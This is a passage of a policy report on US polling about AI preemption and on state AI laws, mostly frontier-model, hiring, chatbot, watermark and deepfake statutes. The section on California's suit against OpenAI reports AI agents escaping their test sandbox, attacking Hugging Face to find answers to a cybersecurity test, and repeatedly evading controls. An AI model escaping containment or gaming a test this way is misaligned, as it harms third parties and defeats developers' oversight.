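Splitting the government into Congress, the president and the states also helped the tech industry come first in the Fox poll, where 61% of respondents chose one of those three. When a June 2026 poll in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gave likely voters a simpler choice, a similar share, 62%, preferred government-led safety standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. Demand Progress found that only 12% of likely voters trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, so many of the people who trusted the industry "most" in the Fox poll may not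 have trusted it much.

Reports of the Fox result often treat a question about trust as one about who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), written for Fox, said voters were divided over who "should oversee" AI. Public Citizen cites the same poll to say that only one in ten think the president should regulate it. But a voter might trust their governor most and still think that only Congress can regulate a company in another state.

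A May 2026 Fox poll came closer to asking about roles, because voters could assign responsibility to several bodies at once. Balara (2026) reported that 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% state governments. The shares add up to 144%, which means many voters named more than one. The federal government was 12 points ahead of the states, compared with 37 points in Annenberg's survey. Some of the difference between the two surveys probably reflects people who want Washington to lead and the states to keep a large role.

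### Opposition to a ban on state laws

Both polls on the 2025 moratorium found clear opposition, including among supporters of the party that proposed it. In the Echelon poll, Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov surveyed 763 people who voted in 2024, and Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. Voters under 35 opposed it by more than seven to one. Overall, 36% strongly opposed it, the most common answer, and 7% strongly supported it.

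Ten years is a long time in AI, and some people who opposed the moratorium might have accepted a shorter one. In the Echelon poll, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which is unsurprising because the wording made the length sound worse.

In November 2025, when House leaders were considering preemption for the annual defense bill, the Institute for Family Studies polled voters again. The new question no longer mentioned ten years but asked about adding the measure to a military spending bill. The result hardly changed, with 57% against and 19% in favor, and the institute concluded that voters had not changed their minds. But the new wording gave people a second reason to say no, since they might object to putting an unrelated measure in a defense bill. When Demand Progress asked about that directly, voters sided 48% to 30% with the argument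 that preemption did not belong in the defense bill.

Among Trump voters, 43% opposed the preemption proposal, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. Opponents were the largest group but not a majority, although the institute's summary also claims that "majorities across parties" rejected the proposal.

Opposition was weaker in a poll from the same month that didn't mention the military bill. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, according to ScheerPost's *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025). It described a bill that would prevent states from passing their own AI laws and asked whether states should be allowed to make them. Respondents favored allowing state laws by 52% to 35%, and even Republicans did so by 47% to 41%.

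The largest of these polls, YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), asked 14,928 adults on 26 November whether they supported or opposed the federal government blocking state AI laws, without mentioning a time limit, bill or party. Neither side reached a majority. YouGov surveyed all adults, while the other polls surveyed voters, who tend to follow these disputes more closely than nonvoters. Even so, the "three to one" ratio in several headlines seems to depend on the specific proposals described to respondents. The more general finding is that more voters oppose a ban on state AI laws than support one.

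Demand Progress found that 46% of voters say they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported a ban on state AI laws, while 30% say they would be more likely. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and asking them directly about an issue encourages them to treat it as important.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this problem with a randomized experiment. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in larger samples from Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. Each respondent learned about a candidate of one party with one position on AI:

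- making AI companies liable for harms to children;
- limiting state regulation of AI;
- speeding up permits for power plants that serve AI data centers.

Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Because the combinations were assigned at random, differences between the groups should reflect the candidate's party and position. Candidates who backed liability gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Nationally, Republican-aligned voters were fairly neutral toward candidates who wanted to limit state laws, but those in the six states were more negative, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. This suggests that a Republican candidate who backs preemption would lose little support among Republican voters nationally, but may lose more in some states. The researchers advise taking what people say about switching votes "with a grain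 of salt".

### Support for a single national standard

TechNet's poll is the strongest evidence for the industry's position. Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November 2025, and 71% preferred a single national policy on AI development to separate policies in the 50 states. Respondents had to choose one of the two "even if neither is exactly right" and could not answer "not sure".

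The question also offered only one federal policy or 50 state ones, not a federal minimum that states could exceed. Demand Progress included that option in a poll a day or two later, and 53% chose it, while 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not add to.

Support for one exclusive standard was therefore about half as high when the alternative also included a federal rule. The surveys had different pollsters and samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is too large to be due to chance, and the most likely explanation is that many people in TechNet's 71% wanted national rules without wanting to forbid state ones. Republicans were the exception in the Demand Progress poll, preferring the exclusive standard by 46% to 38%, while Democrats rejected it by 61% to 24%.

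TechNet's wording may also have affected the answers. "Mandating" makes state action sound burdensome, and a "development policy" could mean help for the industry rather than rules for it. Someone could have chosen the national policy because they wanted Washington to fund AI research.

Later in the survey, Morning Consult asked people to react to a series of statements, nearly all of them arguments for national rules. Respondents read that state laws were fragmented, that small companies would struggle to follow them and that China might overtake the United States, but they got only one sentence in favor of leaving regulation to the states. When Morning Consult then repeated its original question, support for a national policy had risen by only four points, to 75%, which is the figure TechNet puts first in its summary.

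The summary also changes the meaning of another result. It says 68% of voters believe state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but Morning Consult asked about *national* security standards. Many people who oppose a state role in national security would still let a state require a chatbot company to protect its customers' data.

Morning Consult's survey included a split-sample test, in which two groups read different versions of the same statement. One version said that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and the other said the same about "large states like California or Texas". Agreement was 64% with the first version and 60% with the second, a gap that could be due to chance. Disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, which is less likely to be chance. Naming two powerful states, one governed by each party,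 seems to have made the argument slightly less persuasive, though the test did not measure whether people want preemption.

Agree-or-disagree statements produced large majorities for both sides of the debate. In TechNet's poll, 69% agreed that a single national standard was important for keeping American companies competitive. In Echelon's, 77% agreed that states should have the right to make laws about technology and that Congress should not take it away. Some of this is probably agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. But the two statements are compatible, and 70% of TechNet's respondents endorsed a combination of them, agreeing that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", while 13% disagreed.

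### Confidence in the federal government

Many people who want federal regulation doubt that the government would do it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a Fox News poll from around the same time in which 63% lacked confidence in the federal government.

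The five-point rise in Pew's figures hides much larger changes within the parties. These are the shares with little or no confidence, with independents counted under the party they lean toward:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |
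| Companies to use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |

Much of this probably reflects views of the president, as with the party gap in demand for regulation, since Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the two surveys. When Annenberg asked how Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation as president, 73% of Democrats said better than Trump and 68% of Republicans said worse. Party loyalty is not the only influence, though, since most Republicans still lacked confidence in the government under a Republican president, and Democrats also lost some confidence in the companies.

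Another Pew result, from 2025, looks more favorable to the government. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44% trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. This result is not directly comparable with the other two figures, so the three together do not show that distrust fell sharply and then jumped by 20 points. The question asked about trust in "the U.S." rather than confidence in its government, and "some" trust is an easy answer for a person with lukewarm feelings.

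Many Democrats want the federal government to lead on AI regulation despite having little confidence in it. In Annenberg's survey, 57% of Democrats chose the federal government to lead. In Pew's, taken during the same weeks, 74% had little or no confidence in federal regulation. If both samples represent the same population, at least 31% of Democrats held both views (57 + 74 − 100). They may think that AI is a national problem and that a different president would handle it better.

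Pew's figures suggest why a voter might want to keep state laws in place, since the states can still act if the current administration or a future one neglects AI. But Pew did not ask about confidence in state governments, so its figures do not show that people expect the states to do a better job than the federal government.

### Wanting both, and what happens once Congress acts

People can consistently want federal leadership and oppose a ban on state laws, because a federal minimum would give them both. In the Echelon poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. The 53% who chose a federal minimum in the Demand Progress survey endorsed this combination more explicitly.

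Toscano and Stone asked the same people separate questions about Congress and the states. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and 62% thought state governments should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes. So at least 42% held both views, and probably more.

It is less clear what people want to happen to state laws once Congress has passed a law of its own. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose among three arrangements:

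- 50% would allow states to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation;
- 20% would allow states to set their own AI regulations;
- 16% would not allow states to regulate AI.

The remaining 14% were not sure. Letting states act until Congress does was the most popular answer among Democrats (54%), Republicans (47%) and independents (48%).

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) combines the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority, at least for now. Combining the first and third groups is just as reasonable, and by that count 66% would accept an end to state regulation once a federal law exists. Each side of the preemption debate can therefore cite a majority.

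The second sum may overstate support for preemption, because the AI Policy Institute did not offer a federal floor as an answer. People who wanted Congress to set rules that states could add to may have chosen "until Congress passes federal legislation" as the closest option. That option also does not specify what the federal law would contain, so some respondents may have imagined a strict law and might object if Congress replaced their state's rules with a weak one.

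Demand Progress came closest to testing a compromise, telling respondents that some people consider preemption sensible if it comes with a federal standard that includes transparency requirements for major AI companies. In response, 31% agreed that it would make sense to prevent states from regulating AI, while 56% wanted states to remain free to go further. Earlier in the survey, 35% had said that states should not be allowed to make AI laws, so the offer of a federal standard does not appear to have increased support for preemption. Republicans were almost evenly split, with 44% for continued state regulation and 40% for preemption.

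This is weak evidence about how Americans would view a more generous trade. Transparency requirements are a much smaller concession than mandatory safety tests or a right to sue. The question also came last, and only 1,468 of the original 2,257 respondents answered it. Earlier questions had presented preemption as a Republican policy and described the Democrats' efforts to block it, which may have encouraged people to side with their party. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in support for limiting the states was 11 points at the start of the survey and 18 points on this question.

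In the two polls, support for preemption paired with a federal law ranges from 31% to 66%, depending on the law and the other choices offered. A better test would randomly assign respondents to three groups. The first would judge a ban on state laws alone, the second a ban combined with transparency rules, and the third a ban combined with mandatory testing and liability. All three groups could also choose a federal floor. None of these pollsters has run such a test, so members of Congress who offer a strict national law in exchange for preemption cannot yet know whether most voters would support that trade.

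## What state AI laws require and how they are enforced

State AI laws mostly regulate one product or one use at a time. Some cover only the few companies that train the largest models, while others cover employers, chatbot operators or anyone who fakes a singer's voice. Most require disclosure or a written procedure rather than banning a product, and a state attorney general usually enforces them. Several of the best-known laws are not yet in force. New York's law on the largest models starts on 1 January 2027, Illinois's audit requirement starts a year later, and Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions has never taken effect.

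### How many AI laws there are

More than 1,500 AI bills were under consideration in the states in 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), which expected the year to break previous records. Only a small share of them become law. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives the counts of a technology policy center at New York University:

| Period | AI laws enacted | States that enacted them |
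|---|---|---|
| To 1 July 2025 | 121 | 39 |
| All of 2025 | 159 | 46 |
| To 1 July 2026 | 109 | 29 |

The 2026 total has risen since July because California's legislature finishes its work in late summer. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly every state that held a 2026 legislative session introduced an AI bill and that California enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas.

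Other counts differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI law. Goodwin cites a Stanford University report that counted 150 laws for 2025. The NYU center's figure of 159 excludes 37 laws on data centers, which would bring the total to 196. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* counts any bill with an AI "nexus", which could include a school curriculum bill with one clause about chatbots. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, listed only eight states as "now enforcing AI laws" in July 2026.

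Even an accurate count of enacted laws is a poor measure of how much regulation companies face. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) points out that most of these laws either do something minor, such as setting up a study committee, or put no duties on companies that develop or use AI. The count can also include laws that weaken earlier ones.

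### Frontier-model safety

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models. California went first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower.

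The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, and owes more duties:

- A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages risks from using its models internally.
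- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
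- Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

Developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large.

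A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds and tests, then requires it to follow what it has published. The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company can shorten its tests, but it must publish the revised framework and justify the change within 30 days. If it drops the tests without revising the framework, the state can seek a penalty.

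*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends this design as a response to uncertainty. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that a developer could comply fully with a poor framework.

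#### How the three frontier laws differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, follows the same model and also requires outside audits.

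Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) sets out many of the differences between them:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 Sept 2025 | 19 Dec 2025; amended 27 Mar 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit 1 Jan 2028 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and the state emergency agency |
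| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as an addition to an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national compliance standard. The second description is more accurate for now, because the laws share their main definitions and a company can publish one framework for all three. New York could still diverge, because its new office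 can write its own detailed rules.

The most important difference is that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls and report any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

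An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, but does not certify that its models are safe. Illinois does not license these auditors, so the quality of the audits will depend on who enters the business. California began in 2026 by regulating auditors, though it has no general requirement that frontier developers hire them. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one new California law has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors, and another creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits.

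The ownership filing is less prominent, but the penalty for not filing could be more severe than a fine. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state.

The Illinois act also lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules are at least as strict on incident reporting and require comparable independent audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the act does not let private individuals sue, so enforcement depends entirely on state officials.

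### Automated decisions in hiring, lending and housing

In 2024 Colorado passed the country's broadest law on discrimination by AI systems. It covered "high-risk" systems that make decisions, or help substantially to make them, about a person's job, loan, housing, education, insurance or health care, among other things. As first enacted, the law worked in four steps:

1. The developer had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give its customers information about the system's data, limits and known risks.
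2. The deployer, such as a bank or employer using the system, had to run a risk-management program and assess the system's impact every year.
3. Before the decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using AI.
4. After an unfavorable decision, it had to explain the reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Violations carried penalties of up to $20,000 each under the state's consumer-protection statute.

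None of this took effect. Legislators first moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April a federal court halted enforcement after the company xAI sued. The legislature then revised the law, "significantly scaling back its scope", in Brennen's words. AI Law Tracker gives the new start date as 1 January 2027. Brennen describes 2026 as the year broad protection against algorithmic discrimination nearly collapsed across the states.

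States had more success with narrower rules. At least six new state laws in 2026 restrict how health insurers use AI, including laws in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska restricted using AI to adjust prices. Each law regulates one industry or practice, so legislators do not have to define discrimination for every kind of decision.

The clearest AI employment law now in force is Illinois's HB 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and requires employers to notify workers that they use it. Workers can bring complaints through the existing civil-rights system, a remedy that Colorado's law did not give them.

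California's legislature went further in 2026 with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that it would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system, a ban no other state has. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, a human would have to corroborate its output. The bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September.

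### Training data and watermarks

Two California laws require companies to disclose where AI systems and their output come from. AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of generative AI systems, free or paid, that are offered to Californians and were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The developer must post on its website a summary of the training data that covers the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or data generated by other AI systems. Systems used solely for security or aircraft operation are exempt, as are some built for national defense.

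AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary", so developers can be quite vague. An author could learn from the summary that a company used copyrighted books, but not whether hers were among them. The law has no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices.

SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, deals with the output. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users that are publicly available in California, and applies to images, video and audio but not text. The provider has three main duties:

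- embed a hidden marker in each file that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation;
- let users add a visible label;
- offer a free tool that people can use to check whether a file came from its system.

A provider that licenses its model to another company must require that company to preserve the marking. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

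Newsom signed AB 853 in October 2025, according to Center Forward (2026). The law extended the scheme to large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices, and delayed the start of SB 942 to 2 August 2026.

Hidden markers are less useful against people who want to deceive. SB 942 requires the markers to be hard to remove only as far as is technically feasible, and a deceiver can use a small or foreign tool that doesn't add one. A picture without a marker therefore may not be genuine.

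### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots, which are designed to hold personal conversations and maintain something like a relationship with the user, became the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026. Brennen counts more than 100 bills and 14 new laws by July. Eight of the laws came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Only California and New York had enacted such laws in 2025.

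California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was the model for many later chatbot laws. It covers operators of companion chatbots but not ordinary customer-service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

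When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Unlike the frontier laws, SB 243 lets injured people sue. They can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York left enforcement of its chatbot law to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

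The additional duties in SB 243 depend on the operator knowing a user's age, so a company that does not ask may avoid some of them. States disagree about how to fix this. Republican bills are more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight, which would protect more children but also make adults prove their age. California has enacted more chatbot bills since SB 243.

### Deepfakes

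State deepfake laws, like the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, usually target people who make or spread a fake rather than the model's developer. Many states have criminal laws on sexual deepfakes and also restrict deceptive deepfakes of election candidates. The election laws are more vulnerable in court because they regulate political speech.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, is a leading state law against the unauthorized use of people's voices and likenesses. It protects everyone in the state, not only celebrities. Victims can sue for damages and a court order to stop the use, and a record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. The law also makes a company liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to imitate particular people without authorization. That provision probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that can imitate a singer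 but has many other uses.

New York requires anyone who knowingly produces an ad with a "synthetic performer" to disclose it. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that looks human but is not a recognizable person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Governor Hochul announced on 9 June 2026 that the law was in effect, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

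### The Texas statute

Texas has a single act that covers many uses of AI, but it regulates them much more lightly than Colorado planned to. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, and forbids doing so with the intent to:

- encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes;
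- discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
- produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes;
- violate people's constitutional rights.

The word "intent" greatly limits the law. Suppose a bank's lending model rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances, and nobody at the bank wanted that result. Under Colorado's original law, the bank could have been liable for failing to take reasonable care. In Texas, the act makes clear that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so the state would need other evidence. (Federal lending law still applies in both places.)

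State agencies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and they may not use AI to score citizens on their social behavior.

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the state's AI act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for failing to fix a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. Companies can defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognized risk-management framework, such as the voluntary one from NIST, the federal standards institute. The act overrides any AI rules that Texas cities and counties adopt, and Congress is considering the same kind of preemption for state laws.

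### General law and California's suit against OpenAI

AI companies must also obey laws that are not specific to AI. In July 2025, for example, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state relied on consumer-protection and fair-lending law.

The largest test of general law began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity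 test and had accessed five customer datasets.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

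The second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. California local governments have used it against former makers of lead paint. The argument here is that unsafe experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself. This claim is less certain to succeed than the deception claim, because a court would have to treat OpenAI's way of testing models as a continuing danger to the public.

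OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls. It said that the incident had not affected its services or its customers' data, and that it was adding monitoring and better isolating its test environments. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, as well as restitution and any profits from the violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities, so the total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. One entity would have to commit 400 violations to owe the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The court orders could matter more than the money because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

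The case also exposes a gap in the frontier laws. Under the definition the three states largely share, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack seems to have fallen well short of those thresholds.

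One other part of the definition requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But it excludes such behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test was such an evaluation. So a developer might lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report any incident. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may be more relevant to the case, and the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute.

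### Enforcement and effects so far

No state appears to have collected a penalty under SB 53, the Texas act or California's laws on training data and watermarks. This is weak evidence about how strictly states will enforce them, since all four took effect in 2026 and Texas must give companies time to fix a violation before it can sue. California is also still deciding how to apply SB 53. In November 2026, Ziosi listed three open choices: which companies the state should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

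Outsiders will find it hard to judge compliance. Illinois exempts incident reports and unredacted audits from its public-records law, partly to protect trade secrets and security. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymized summaries of incidents. Illinois's first equivalent summary is due in 2029.

There is no good evidence yet that the laws have made AI safer. Leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so their frameworks are little evidence of the law's effect. A better test would be whether companies that had no framework now adopt one, and whether any company delays a release because its framework requires it.

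New York City has had discouraging results with a similar disclosure rule. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether their software was covered. The frontier laws leave developers less discretion over whether they are covered, since that depends on computing power and revenue. But developers have similar discretion over what counts as a dangerous capability, and only Illinois will require a yearly outside check of their compliance.

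## The case for a single national rule

The best argument for a single national rule is that AI developers train a model once and offer it everywhere, so a state that regulates training regulates it for the whole country. Trade associations focus more on cost, saying that differing state laws add expense without improving safety, hurt small firms most, and cause delays that help China. The evidence for these claims is weak. The best-known figure, $600 billion in federal savings, comes from a calculation that attributes nearly all the growth AI might bring to preemption.

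### One state's rule for the whole country

Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, explains why a state cannot easily confine a rule about training to its own borders. Training a leading model costs millions or sometimes billions of dollars, so developers do not train a separate one for each state. If California required developers to change how they train their models, people in Texas would get the changed models too, although they had no vote on the California law. Developers could avoid the rule by no longer offering their models in California, but Frazier assumes they would not give up so many users.

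Frazier contrasts this with a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. Farmers elsewhere could in theory raise only some of their pigs to California's standard, but a developer cannot train only part of a model to it. In its March 2026 framework, the White House similarly called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update.

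This is a good argument against state rules that dictate how to train a model, but the main state laws mostly don't do that. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. California's chatbot law requires regular reminders for children, which a company can limit to users in California because it can adjust a chatbot's behavior by location after training. Frazier would leave much of this to the states, including the use of AI in schools, policing and health care. Frazier's model bill would stop states from regulating the development and distribution of AI models for three years, with waivers for some state experiments.

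The complaint that companies face fifty different sets of rules partly conflicts with the complaint that one state makes the rules for everyone. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Google and Meta among others, makes both in its *Department of Justice Request for Information on State Laws* (2025). It says companies must either obey the strictest state's law nationwide or build costly systems to treat users differently by location. But a company that obeys the strictest law everywhere follows one set of rules, so its extra costs come from the strictness of that law, not from the variety of state laws.

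A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because state frontier laws increasingly work as national standards. This is a fair answer to the concern about cost, but it supports Frazier's point about democracy, because if the laws of California, New York and Illinois are national standards, legislators in three states are making rules for the other 47.

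### Duplicated duties and true conflicts

State laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking another, and the three frontier laws do not appear to conflict. A company that reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, and neither California nor New York forbids the yearly audit that Illinois requires.

The state laws do create duplicated work. A company has to file similar reports with several offices and track amendments in each state, and several attorneys general could penalize it for the same lapse. A federal law could remove this duplication but would probably keep the main duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the frontier provisions in the June 2026 federal draft "borrow heavily" from the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft would also have required a check by a licensed outside organization every six months, twice as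 often as Illinois requires.

Differences between state laws matter more for companies that use AI to make decisions about people. NetChoice gives the example of an employer that uses one AI hiring tool and faces an impact assessment in Colorado, a bias audit in New York and liability for discriminatory results in New Jersey. The details are unreliable, because NetChoice attributes the bias audit to New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, not hiring. But New York City has a bias-audit law, so an employer could face a similar combination. Complying with all of it would be tedious but possible.

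States might also define AI products differently, a worry Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) raised on the December 2026 panel that Keith reported. A company would then need legal advice just to find out which laws apply to it. In its latest survey of state legislation, CCIA also warns of inconsistent enforcement standards and broad liability for what users do with AI, according to Jones.

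The number of state AI bills is a poor guide to the number of conflicts between state laws. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), an analysis by its chief economist, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, had become law. It suggests that each state could pass two or three AI laws every year, each conflicting with at least one other state's, but it names no pair of laws that conflict now.

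### Age checks and limits on personal data

As an example of conflicting laws, Schruers said some require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. A company can check age by inspecting an identity document, estimating age from a photo of the user's face, or accepting a digital credential, all of which can involve sensitive data.

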